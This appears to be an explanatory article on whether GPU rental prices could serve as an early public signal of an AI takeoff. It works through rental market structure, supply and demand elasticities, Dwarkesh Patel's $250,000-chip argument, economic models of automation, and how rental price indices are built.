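# Compute rental prices as a real-time signal for monitoring an AI takeoff

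## What compute rental prices are and what they might reveal

Compute rental prices are what companies charge for temporary use of AI chips. The unit is the GPU-hour, one chip for one hour, which typically costs a few dollars in 2026. Several firms publish these prices daily, and some observers want to use them to watch for a sudden jump in what AI can do. AI systems need chips to run, so if they became able to do far more valuable work, companies would bid more for the chips. Because manufacturers cannot add many chips in a few months, the bidding would push up rents. Dwarkesh Patel's *why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026) estimates that a chip that could do a human software engineer's job should rent for over $250,000 a year, about fifteen times the going rate.

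### The rental market

An accelerator, or GPU (graphics processing unit, after its original use), is a chip that performs many calculations at once. AI models consist largely of multiplications that can be done in parallel, so they run much faster on accelerators than on ordinary processors. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300, in order of release, and each has its own rental price.

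Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out accelerators. So do neoclouds, which are newer, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius whose main business is renting them out. Their customers include AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, start-ups, and large firms in other industries. Some companies both rent out accelerators and rent them from others. Microsoft has its own data centres, but *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts its spending with neoclouds at about $200 million a month. By mid-2026 Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 accelerators.

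An on-demand tenant pays by the hour and can leave at any time, and the provider does not take the chip back before then. Interruptible capacity costs less because the provider may reclaim it at short notice, so it suits work that can stop and restart. Amazon began selling interruptible capacity in 2009 as EC2 Spot Instances. Customers at first bid for idle machines, and Amazon later moved to prices that follow longer-run supply and demand, according to the consultancy BCG. However, "spot price" can also mean the price of any compute for immediate use, including on-demand. Under a term contract, the tenant commits to a fixed rate for a set period, often one to five years. *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that rental data for the B200 chip now cover spot access and terms of one and two years.

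Using a price as a signal requires knowing which of these rates it is. Among term contracts, only the rates on new ones reflect the current market. On-demand prices can change at any time, but they lose meaning when nobody can rent at them. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, on-demand capacity was unavailable for all types of GPU in early 2026, and tenants who had some would not give it up despite higher prices.

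The largest buyers mostly stay out of the spot market. Dwarkesh Patel points out that labs need large numbers of chips and security for their models and their customers' information, and he puts the rate Google pays SpaceX at roughly twice the spot price. BCG adds that big users negotiate discounts privately, so they rarely pay the prices on providers' websites. Public figures also show a gap between advertised and transaction prices. In mid-October 2026, an index of neocloud transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, as EconoTimes reported in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

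Tenants use accelerators for training and inference. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers against large amounts of data, and one run can last three months or more. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training is an investment in a later model, so only inference delivers AI labour, the work that people would otherwise get paid to do. Dwarkesh Patel cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and he thinks the share had reached half or more by mid-2026. Since many accelerators can do either job, a rental price reflects both today's demand for AI work and the labs' investment in future models. Rents could rise after a large fundraising round even if AI's abilities had not changed.

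### What would count as a takeoff

A takeoff is a period in which AI capability, and the economic value of AI labour, rise much faster than before. There is no agreed threshold for what counts as one. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The scheme does not specify how to tell whether a takeoff has occurred. Three processes could each be called a takeoff, and they need not happen at the same time.

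One is faster progress in capability. The testing organisation METR measures this by how long human professionals take to do the tasks that AI agents can complete. That length at first doubled about every seven months. Since 2024 it has doubled about every three months, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

Another is AI doing AI research. In March 2026 AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work on its own, with people overseeing it only in broad terms. By August the share was 26%, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The concern is a feedback loop, in which better AI researchers build better AI researchers. Chan and colleagues model the quality of AI software, *A*, as growing at the rate

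dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where *E* is research effort, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the percentage growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Estimates from three subfields of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty ranges for two of the three reach below 1, and the model leaves out shortages of chips and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, makes a separate and tentative calibration. For acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and the available data suggested a smaller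 effect.

The remaining process is faster economic growth. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on it, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to watching growth figures, since people could lose the chance to steer AI before growth picks up. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises an arithmetic problem. Suppose AI makes up 1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy doesn't grow. Output goes from 100 to 109, then to 199, then to 1,099. AI grew at a constant rate, yet world output doubles within a year without first doubling over a four-year period. If AI had only doubled each year, the four-year doubling would have come first. A small sector can grow quickly for years before it noticeably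 changes total output. Accelerator rental prices come from the AI sector alone, so the rest of the economy doesn't dilute them.

Gaps between the three can be long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, notes that US factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. A lab could also automate much of its own research while selling nothing new. This would affect rents only if the lab rented more chips or stopped renting out its own.

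### Why a daily price is attractive

Economists call an indicator leading, coincident or lagging depending on whether it moves before, with or after the thing it helps to predict. Building permits usually rise before construction does, while unemployment often keeps rising after a recession has ended. The label depends on the target. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from its deployment in widely used products and from its measurable effects on society. If rental prices rise because customers have started to use a new model, the rise lags the capability, coincides with deployment and leads the productivity statistics. It could lead deployment too, if labs rented chips ahead of a launch they expected to go well.

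The obvious attraction of rental prices is that they are published quickly. National and company accounts come out quarterly, some weeks after the quarter ends. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, produce new data only when somebody runs a new model on them, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years of release. Annual reports are slower still, and the first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, needed two updates before the end of the year. Sarma and colleagues conclude that, if timelines are short, monitoring should resemble quantitative finance, with many indicators tracked in real time.

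In the feedback model, with the average estimates for λ and β, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues calculate that, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. In that time, quarterly accounts would provide five or six readings and a daily index about 500. By the end, a single quarter would contain about two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

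Rental prices are also public, which may matter more than how often they are updated. Chan and colleagues warn that labs could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing, because labs use new systems internally first. Outsiders can track rental prices without any disclosure from a lab. However, Sarma and colleagues consider this sort of indirect evidence far less reliable than the labs' own monitoring, and they prefer combining several imperfect signals to relying on one.

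### From tin to compute futures

The idea that a price can reveal what no single person knows goes back at least to the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued against central planning. Hayek wrote that the facts a planner would need exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in many people's heads, and that much of this knowledge cannot enter statistics. Prices let people act on it anyway. In his example, someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. The few people who know buy more or sell less, the price rises, and tens of thousands of users cut back on tin without learning why.

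The compute market works the same way. An engineer at a lab knows that a new model can finish jobs the old one could not, a salesperson at a neocloud knows how long the waiting list is, and a site manager knows that a data centre will open late. This knowledge can move rental prices even if none of them publishes it.

Hayek thought it "very significant" that tin users need not know whether demand had risen or supply had fallen, since they should use less tin either way. The main difficulty with compute prices is that someone watching for an AI takeoff does need to know why the price rose, and a rise looks the same whether AI has become more useful or a factory has closed.

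He added that prices do this job less well as they become rigid, and that adjustment then shifts to the other terms of the contract. This also applies to compute. According to BCG, until recently AI service providers responded to chip shortages by keeping their flat subscription prices and imposing usage limits, queues and slower service. Prices alone would not have shown the shortage.

A more direct precursor to the proposal is a forum essay written when OpenAI was planning to spend $500 billion on infrastructure. The essay noted that compute is perishable, since unused GPU-hours can't be stored the way a power company stockpiles coal. It proposed compute futures, contracts that fix a price now for, say, 100 million H100-hours in some later month. Labs that expected demand to rise sharply would buy them and labs that saw progress stalling would sell, so the forward curve, the series of prices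 for successive future dates, would work as a prediction market on AI progress. The essay also proposed "intelligence futures", contracts for a quantity of AI output such as a billion tokens (the small units of text that models process) from a model of a given standard. High prices for AI output would show that people had found valuable uses for it. The essay did not claim that low prices would show the opposite, because strong competition between labs could keep the price of useful output low.

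The essay argued that Nvidia's share price is a poor measure of the market for compute, even though it already responds to changes in sentiment about AI. A share is a claim on one manufacturer's profits, which depend on Nvidia's market share and its power to set prices. A successful rival chip could sink the share price while demand for compute soared. The share price also doesn't show how busy existing chips are, where they are scarce, or what customers pay for a model's answers. The essay compared relying on it to an airline hedging its fuel bill by buying shares in Boeing. The argument holds up well. A share price also reflects many years of expected profits, so news about the distant future can move it on a day when nothing has changed in the market for chips.

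One reader of the essay doubted that futures would work for compute. The reader argued that operators of power stations and factories know their needs years ahead, while buyers of compute often don't know theirs a few months out and can switch suppliers if one becomes expensive. The author replied that labs already forecast their needs whenever they decide to build a data centre. According to BCG, futures on chip rentals have since begun to emerge, although a forward curve can only be as informative as the rental prices it is based on.

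### The links in the chain

Between a change in what AI can do and a person who learns of it from a rental price lie five links:

1. The value of AI work. An hour of chip time has to produce work that is worth more than before, whether because the model can do harder tasks or because it does the same tasks with less computation.

2. Willingness to pay. The firms that run the models have to earn enough from that work, or expect to earn enough, to bid more for chips.

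3. The market price. The bids have to reach a market in which rents can move. A lab that runs a better model on chips it already owns, or has already rented at a fixed rate, places no new bid.

4. The published index. Somebody has to collect the prices and make them comparable. Silicon Data, publisher of the *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, also offers a daily rental index for each of six accelerators, but a private deal enters an index only if one of the parties reports it.

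5. Interpretation. The reader has to separate a rise in the value of AI work from a late shipment of chips, a burst of cheap credit or one popular product, any of which could produce the same line on the chart.

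## How the value of AI work would reach the price of a GPU-hour

A company rents another GPU-hour only if it expects the hour to earn more than it costs. Economists call the extra revenue from one more unit of an input its marginal value product. The most the company will pay for the hour is this revenue minus the other expenses of using it. For inference, the revenue comes from the extra answers, while for training the company has to guess at revenue a year or two away.

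### The last use served

If tenants compete for a fixed number of chips, the rent ends up close to the value of the least valuable use that still gets chips. Suppose 100 chips are available. Drug researchers want 20 and would earn $30 an hour from each, programmers want 30 and would earn $12, and chatbot companies want 50 and would earn $4. Makers of short videos would take any number at $2. The rent must be between $2 and $4, because above $4 the chatbot companies would leave and half the chips would stand idle, and below $2 the video makers would start bidding.

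More valuable AI work raises rents only if it takes chips away from other uses. If a better model doubles the programmers' earnings to $24 an hour, the rent stays the same, because the programmers already had all the chips they wanted. The rent rises only if the better model also makes them want more chips. If they want 80 instead of 30, they and the drug researchers take all 100, the chatbot companies drop out, and the rent rises to somewhere between $4 and $24.

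### The $250,000 chip

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave himself two hours to write his July 2026 essay, which contains two separate arguments for expensive compute.

One starts from revenue. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, while the labs' compute only tripled. By definition,

revenue = GPU-hours × share used for inference × rent per GPU-hour × revenue per dollar of inference compute

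If GPU-hours triple and revenue grows tenfold, the other three terms together have to grow 3.3-fold. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that labs want to spend a much larger share on inference, since that takes chips away from training their next models. He also finds it implausible that profit margins would reach the mid-90s, as they would have to if they alone supplied the increase. At a margin of 80%, a lab collects $5 for each dollar of compute, and collecting 3.3 times as much would mean a margin of 94%. If he is right on both counts, rents have to rise.

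In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, tells his interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) that he believes labs have already begun to shift compute from inference to research. If so, the argument is stronger, because margins and rents would have to account for even more of the revenue growth. But the argument depends on revenue continuing to grow tenfold, and Dwarkesh Patel sees "no deep reason" for that to happen. If growth slowed to threefold, rents would not have to rise at all.

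His other argument concerns a software engineer. It needs four premises:

1. A model can do the whole job of a human software engineer.
2. It can do so on one H100, or on an equivalent amount of newer hardware.
3. The work is worth what employers pay for it now, which he puts at over $250,000 a year.
4. Whoever owns the chip can charge its tenant nearly all of that.

Premise 1 describes a possible future. In August 2026 Dwarkesh Patel still thought models were far from fully automating a white-collar job.

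An engineer who costs $250,000 a year costs $28.54 an hour when the total is spread over all 8,760 hours. Dwarkesh Patel calls this fifteen times the spot price, which implies a spot price of $1.90. The nearest published index price is higher. According to a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (Jeong, 2026), the compute exchange Ornn had the H100 at $2.69 in early August 2026 and $3.28 on 7 September. The multiple is 10.6 at the August price, 8.7 at the September price, and 10.4 at the mid-October transaction price of $2.74 from EconoTimes. Fifteen would be correct in August for an engineer who costs $353,000 a year, which is consistent with the essay's "over $250k". The discrepancy matters little to the argument, and the multiple in the essay's title is only "10x".

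Other assumptions matter much more. The table varies them one at a time and then together, taking 2,000 hours as a person's working year.

| Assumption | Value per GPU-hour | Multiple of $2.69 |
|---|---|---|
| One chip does one engineer's yearly work, worth $250,000 | $28.54 | 10.6 |
| The chip works at an engineer's pace for all 8,760 hours | $125.00 | 46 |
| Each AI engineer needs eight chips | $3.57 | 1.3 |
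| An extra engineer's yearly work is worth only $50,000 | $5.71 | 2.1 |
| All three changes together | $3.13 | 1.2 |

The number of chips each AI worker would need is especially hard to guess. A large model runs across many chips, but those chips serve many users at once, so the number could be well above or below one. At August's rent, an AI engineer that needed eleven chips would cost more than a human engineer.

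In the August interview, Dwarkesh Patel tried the same calculation with electricity in place of chips. He guessed that a gigawatt of data centres could run about a million white-collar workers. At $100,000 each, they would produce $100 billion a year, which he found "surprisingly low". That is $100 million per megawatt. Dylan Patel put the usual cost of compute at $10–15 million per megawatt, so the work would be worth about 7 to 10 times the cost of the compute.

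### Demand against supply

The $28.54 is what a tenant could afford to pay. What it would actually pay depends on how many chips there are and how strongly buyers and sellers react to the price. Let *P* be the rent and *Q* the number of GPU-hours. A simple form for the two sides of the market is

demand: Q = D · P^(−εd)

supply: Q = S · P^(εs)

where εd and εs are the elasticities of demand and supply, both as positive numbers. *D* and *S* shift the two curves. When *D* doubles, tenants want twice as many GPU-hours as before at the same rent. Setting demand equal to supply and taking logarithms gives

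change in ln P = (change in ln D − change in ln S) / (εd + εs)

Suppose demand shifts tenfold in a year while supply triples, demand has an elasticity of 1, and nobody can build extra chips in response to the price. The rent rises by a factor of 10/3, or 3.3. Other values give quite different answers:

| Demand shift | Supply shift | Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
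| ×10 | ×3 | 1 | 0 | ×3.3 |
| ×10 | ×3 | 2 | 0 | ×1.8 |
| ×10 | ×3 | 1 | 0.5 | ×2.2 |
| ×3 | ×3 | 1 | 0 | unchanged |
| ×2 | ×3 | 1 | 0 | ×0.67 |

In the last row, AI work has become valuable enough for tenants to want twice as many chips, and spending on compute doubles, but the rent falls by a third. Rent can therefore fall even while AI is progressing rapidly.

The equation is easy to misuse because a rise in the value of a GPU-hour can change the quantity demanded by a different factor. If every GPU-hour becomes ten times as valuable, tenants will pay ten times as much for the quantity they already rent. With an elasticity of 1, this is equivalent to a tenfold shift in *D*. With an elasticity of 2, it is equivalent to a hundredfold shift, and the rent rises 5.8-fold instead of the 1.8-fold that a tenfold shift would produce.

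The elasticities are uncertain. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a preliminary estimate of just above one for the short-run elasticity of demand for language models. Demand for GPU-hours could be much less elastic. If compute makes up a fifth of the price of an answer and the lab passes on only its extra cost, a 10% increase in rent raises that price by 2%. Customers then buy about 2% fewer answers, so the elasticity of demand for compute is only about 0.2. With elasticity that low and supply fixed, a 10% increase in demand would raise rents by about 60%. Small mismatches between supply and demand could therefore cause large price swings without a takeoff. Over a longer period, tenants can switch to smaller models or write more efficient software, which makes demand more elastic and the swings smaller.

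### How fast the supply of chips can grow

Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the world's AI computing capacity triples each year and breaks this down as 1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8.

The 1.4 is the yearly improvement in chips. It matches the usual statement of Moore's law, in which chip performance doubles about every two years, or grows by a factor of about 1.41 a year. It may be too low for AI, since Dylan Patel credits the newest accelerators with three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation.

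The 1.2 stands for new factories, which depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the smallest features on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, with mirrors from Carl Zeiss. Dwarkesh Patel expects this bottleneck to last until at least 2030, and Dylan Patel expects ASML to be making about 100 machines a year by then.

Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel disagreed about whether money could speed this up. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that $6 billion of factory investment yields a gigawatt of chips every year, and that each gigawatt earns the labs $100 billion a year. Over five years, the first year's chips would earn that amount five times, the second year's four times, and so on, for a total of $1.5 trillion. Even if other costs took half, the return would be more than 100 times the investment, and he found it hard to believe that nobody would pay for more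 mirrors. Dylan Patel agreed that it would happen eventually, but he didn't expect it in 2026, 2027 or 2028, because suppliers react slowly and capital is short. If he is right, the supply elasticity is close to zero for a year or two and much higher over a decade.

The factor of 1.8 comes from AI taking wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips, from phones and other devices. It looks like the weakest of the three numbers. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI's share of N3, an advanced manufacturing process at the Taiwanese company TSMC, to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. That is a factor of 1.43, and going from 86% to 100% would add a one-time factor of only 1.16. Patel also says this source of growth is about to run out. Without it, supply grows about 1.7-fold a year (1.4 × 1.2).

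Dylan Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. If performance per watt improves three- to fivefold every two years, the computing power added each year grows 2.9- to 3.7-fold in 2027 and 2.4- to 3.1-fold in 2028. This roughly fits a threefold rate for now, with some slowing later.

Forecasts of scarcity have a poor record, and Dwarkesh Patel raises the Simon–Ehrlich wager on metal prices as an objection to his own view. He replies that chip supply responds to demand much more slowly than mining does.

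### Who keeps the surplus

Premise 4 drew the sharpest criticism. One reader of Dwarkesh Patel's essay objected that the premise confuses value with price. An H100 may produce $250,000 worth of engineering work, but its rent depends on how users, labs, cloud companies and chipmakers divide that sum.

GPU rents reflect only the value that tenants pass on to cloud companies, so they leave out whatever users and labs keep. They eventually reflect what goes to Nvidia, TSMC and the makers of memory chips, because cloud companies have to recover what they pay for hardware. Dylan Patel thinks users have kept most of the value so far. His examples are the trading firm Jane Street, which sponsors the podcast, and Meta, which he says gains far more from using Anthropic's models to improve its advertising than Anthropic earns in profit.

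Labs have also begun to keep much of the value of AI work. Until about 2025 they lost money on serving their models, while their hardware suppliers made large profits. By August 2026, according to Dylan Patel, Anthropic was bringing in as much as $50 million of revenue per megawatt, on compute that usually cost $10–15 million. Dwarkesh Patel found the gap strange, because a lab that can turn $10 of compute into $50 of revenue ought to keep bidding for chips until the rent approaches $50.

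Part of the explanation may be that revenue of $50 million per megawatt is an average. To sell more answers, a lab has to cut its price, and the cut also applies to the answers it was already selling. With a demand elasticity of ε, an extra dollar's worth of output raises revenue by only 1 − 1/ε dollars. At an elasticity of 1.25, which is "just above one", this is 20 cents. Another megawatt would then add $10 million to revenue rather than $50 million, and the lab would have no reason to pay more than the going rate. This can't be the full explanation, because Anthropic and Google have agreed to pay SpaceX well above that rate.

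Most data centre developers need a signed tenant before they can borrow the money to build, so they fix their price early. For this reason, Dylan Patel expects most compute to sell for under $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. He agrees with much of the case for expensive compute, but he forecasts less than a doubling in price.

The effect of competition between labs on rents depends on the supply of chips. If cloud companies can easily add chips, competition pushes rents down, as the reader who raised the objection expected. Labs undercut each other, and users get the benefit. If chips are scarce, labs can't serve more customers by cutting prices. They can only outbid each other for chips, so their profits go to the chips' owners. The same reader compared compute with Bitcoin mining, where new machines add nothing to the total reward and each machine's earnings fall until they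 barely cover its costs. But when specialised mining chips were scarce, the gains went to their manufacturers and to the factories with advanced capacity.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) instead treats the trained model and its brand as the scarce asset. It explicitly assumes a mature industry in which anyone can rent similar accelerators, so competition removes the excess return on hardware. That assumption poorly describes a market with a chip shortage, but the market could plausibly end up that way.

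Cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what labs can charge more than they limit what chip owners can charge. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. But open-weight models need accelerators too. According to Dylan Patel, almost anyone can rent a rack of chips at $10–15 million per megawatt, download the Chinese model Kimi and earn more than the rent. If rents fell much below that level, more people would do this, which would push rents back up.

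Ornn thinks that open-weight models support demand for old chips in particular. Between March and September 2026, the share of on-demand A100s that were rented rose from 74% to 90%, and their spot price rose by 20%, even though the number on offer grew by 13%. Ornn does not establish that open-weight models were the cause.

Customers have been slow to switch to cheaper models. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, even though they cost six times as much on average as open ones. Dwarkesh Patel expects higher compute prices to strengthen this preference through the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same cost to two goods makes the better one relatively cheaper. Suppose a good model costs $10 per task before compute and a mediocre one costs $2. The good model is 3.7 times as expensive overall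 if the compute for a task costs $1, but only 1.7 times as expensive if the compute costs $10.

The effect depends on both models using similar amounts of compute. Several readers doubted this, since small models often deliver more per dollar, and one suggested that ten copies of a weaker model might be a better use of chips than one copy of the best. Another replied that a thousand copies of the weaker model can fail at a task that ten copies of the stronger one would solve. *Ways to think about token pricing* (2026), by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, leaves open whether the best models can keep improving fast enough to escape this pressure on prices.

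### Ten million new engineers

Premise 3 assumes that an engineer's work keeps its value when AI supplies much more of it. Dwarkesh Patel suspects that if there were ten million more software engineers, each would still be worth $250,000. He warns against the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Economists generally think that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run, because a larger workforce specialises and innovates more. Patel admits that the arrival of AI workers may be too big and too sudden for this reasoning to apply.

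*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) contains a model that helps to separate the two cases. AI is a perfect substitute for people in it, and the wage is

w = (1 − α) · (K / (H + φa))^α

where *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, *H* is human labour, *a* is the amount of AI capital, and φ is the number of workers that one unit of AI replaces. A unit of AI earns φw, so its rent falls together with the wage as AI becomes more plentiful. With α at a conventional one third, doubling the total workforce while capital stays fixed lowers the wage, and the rent on AI, by 21%. If capital doubles as well, neither falls. The argument from immigration works when the rest of the economy has had time to catch up. A takeoff that lasts months would not allow that.

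The model also treats all labour as one thing, but the value of a single profession can fall much faster. If demand for software engineering had an elasticity of 1, having five times as many engineers would cut the value of each to a fifth, or $50,000 a year. That is $5.71 per GPU-hour, about twice the August rent. Dylan Patel also expects a million new engineers to make engineers cheaper.

Readers added that today's $250,000 partly reflects the American cost of living and limits on immigration, neither of which applies to a chip. The chips' owners will spend or invest the money AI workers earn, although perhaps not on the same things as immigrants would. This weakens someone else's objection that, unlike immigrants, AI workers don't spend wages.

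A different objection is that physical work limits the value of more intelligence. In software, more intelligence speeds up nearly every step. In drug development, AI may make designing a molecule just a matter of computing time, but somebody still has to give a patient the first dose and wait. The reader who made this point thought a chip might earn $250,000 at first and $50,000 later. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) reaches a related conclusion with a formal argument. Perception and movement are easy for people but take a great deal of computation, so people could keep essential physical jobs for a long time, or permanently if compute stops growing. Extra thinking is then worth less and less, because the physical steps limit output. But a chip can earn a high rent without physical work, as long as there is enough valuable digital work to occupy all the chips.

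### Better algorithms can push rents either way

A more efficient algorithm lets a chip produce more answers per hour. This makes the chip more productive, but customers also need fewer chips for the same answers. The net effect depends on how many more answers they buy as the price falls. With a fixed number of chips, an efficiency gain of *g* multiplies the rent by

g^(1 − 1/ε)

where ε is the elasticity of demand for answers. At an elasticity of 2, doubling efficiency raises the rent by 41%. At 0.5 it halves the rent, and at exactly 1 the rent does not change.

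Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity just above one, which makes rents a poor signal of productivity gains. SemiAnalysis reports that, with better hardware and software, Blackwell chips in 2026 can produce 30 times as many tokens per second on demanding work as the older Hopper chips did a year before. If software alone made every chip 30 times as productive, rents would rise by 36% at an elasticity of 1.1 and fall by 31% at 0.9. An enormous technical advance could therefore move the price by an unremarkable amount, and nobody can predict the direction from current data.

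Efficiency gains also allow the price of AI's output to fall while the price of compute rises. The 2026 version of the same research, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, finds that the price of a given level of machine intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Expensive chips therefore need not price out frivolous uses such as AI-generated short videos, as a reader replied when Dwarkesh Patel predicted that they would. If rents rise tenfold but a video needs a hundredth of the compute, the video costs a tenth as much as before.

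The better algorithm discussed so far only does existing work more cheaply. But an algorithm that makes new work possible gives chips a new use and shifts the whole demand curve, so an observer would be much more likely to see its effect in rents.

### Wages and compute in formal models

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) builds a model around this distinction. For each type of work, replacing one unit of human work takes α units of compute, and α is infinite if no machine can do the work. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for all types of work, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that compute keeps growing without limit.

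Under these assumptions, AI ends up doing at least part of all "bottleneck" work, meaning work that has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. The wage for a skill that competes with AI becomes

wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker

where *A* is the price of a unit of compute in terms of goods. Output then grows as fast as compute does, and the share of income that goes to labour approaches zero.

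Dwarkesh Patel's calculation solves this equation for *A*. He takes the wage as given at $250,000, sets the compute at one H100 for a year, and works out the rent. In Restrepo's long run, the price of compute determines the wage instead. At August's price of $2.69 an hour, an H100 costs about $23,600 a year. If it could replace an engineer, the rent could rise to $28.54 an hour, the engineer's pay could fall to $23,600, or the two could meet in between. The fewer chips there were, the more of the adjustment would come from the rent rather than the wage.

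Restrepo also describes two ways to get there:

- If compute is the constraint, people know how to automate more work than they have chips for. They automate the most worthwhile work first, so each new chip goes to something less valuable. The value of compute falls steadily throughout the transition.
- If algorithms are the constraint, chips are plentiful and people automate work as soon as they find out how. Each discovery can give existing chips a better use, so the value of compute can jump.

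Rents therefore rise suddenly in the case where algorithms were the bottleneck. Where compute was the bottleneck, AI takes over the economy while compute gets steadily cheaper. The situation in 2026 has features of both, since labs are short of chips and each new model can do more. Restrepo assumes competitive markets in which every input earns exactly what it adds to output, so the question of whether labs keep the surplus doesn't arise in the model.

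*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) comes closer to a forecast for rents. Its model ranks tasks by complexity, and machines can do all those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so a shortage in one holds back the rest. Most of the paper is about wages, which collapse once machines can do everything. In the simulations, this takes 20 years in the baseline AGI scenario and 5 in the aggressive one.

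In an extension they drop the assumption that any capital can do any automated task. A burst of progress suddenly makes a block of tasks automatable, but only with compute, and nobody has built any for that purpose yet. The return on compute then goes through three stages:

1. At first people still do nearly all of the newly automatable work, so a unit of compute earns as much as the labour it replaces. As investors add compute, its return and the wage fall together.
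2. Once machines have taken over all of these tasks, the displaced workers move to other jobs. Wages recover, while the return on compute drops sharply.
3. When its return has fallen to that of other capital, compute becomes an ordinary investment.

The start of this sequence is the formal version of the $250,000 chip, and it requires automation to advance unexpectedly fast. If automation advances slowly and steadily, investors build compute as fast as new tasks appear and never earn an excess return. A high rent would therefore indicate that AI had improved faster than the industry could build compute, which is close to what someone watching for a takeoff wants to know.

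The model probably exaggerates the initial peak because it assumes that compute can never move from one task to another, so newly automated tasks start with none. Real accelerators can run a new AI model as soon as a lab releases it, so the existing stock would start running the new tasks at once.

### When a takeoff would make compute cheap

Korinek and Suh expect the excess return to disappear because people can build more compute, but they say this may take a long time. The price equation gives a rough idea of how long. Suppose the demand elasticity is 1 and AI work suddenly becomes ten times as valuable, then stays at that value. The rent jumps tenfold. If the supply of chips triples each year, the rent is 3.3 times its old level after one year and 1.1 times after two, and it falls below the old level soon afterwards. If supply grows only 1.7-fold a year, the rent takes almost four and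 a half years to return to its old level. If the value of AI work grows steadily instead of jumping, rents rise only while that value grows faster than the supply of chips. Rents could therefore fall during what most people would call a takeoff. For example, they would fall by 17% a year if the value of AI work grew 2.5-fold a year while the supply of chips tripled.

AI could also speed up chip production. Dwarkesh Patel expects that robots will one day turn sand and copper into computers, and that compute will then cost little more than its raw materials and tools. He predicts high rents only for the period before that.

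Automated research might work against this. In an extension of Restrepo's model, AI also does science, and the resulting technology makes every unit of compute more productive. The value of a unit then keeps rising even as the number of units grows. Korinek and Suh also find that automating research can raise the returns on both capital and labour, but they expect scarce resources such as minerals to limit growth eventually.

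## How rental prices are measured

GPU-hours do not trade on a central exchange, so they have no single official price. Privately negotiated rates are often covered by confidentiality agreements, as the cloud company Spheron (2026) points out. Even the US futures regulator, the CFTC, lacks basic figures. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* asks, among other things, what proportion of rentals take place at undisclosed prices, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

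Index publishers estimate the market price from the part of the market they can observe, and their estimates differ. In early December 2026, four published estimates of the hourly price of renting a B200 were $6.62, $7.21, $8.24 and $8.92. The highest was 35% above the lowest.

### From quotes to an index

One firm has written out the whole procedure. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) is a draft rulebook for an hourly index of on-demand H100 rents, and its steps are typical of the field:

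1. Collect. Software retrieves prices from 15 approved providers, none of them a hyperscaler. If a new price fails to arrive, the last one stays in use for up to 24 hours.
2. Standardise. Only the SXM version of the H100 counts, which has faster links to neighbouring chips than the version on a plug-in card. The firm divides the price of a multi-chip machine by the number of chips and deletes duplicate listings.
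3. Remove outliers. A provider drops out if its average price has moved by more than 33% since its last accepted value, or if it is more than 60% away from the median provider. It returns once it is within 30% of the median.
4. Weight. Every remaining quote counts equally, but no provider may make up more than 25% of the total.
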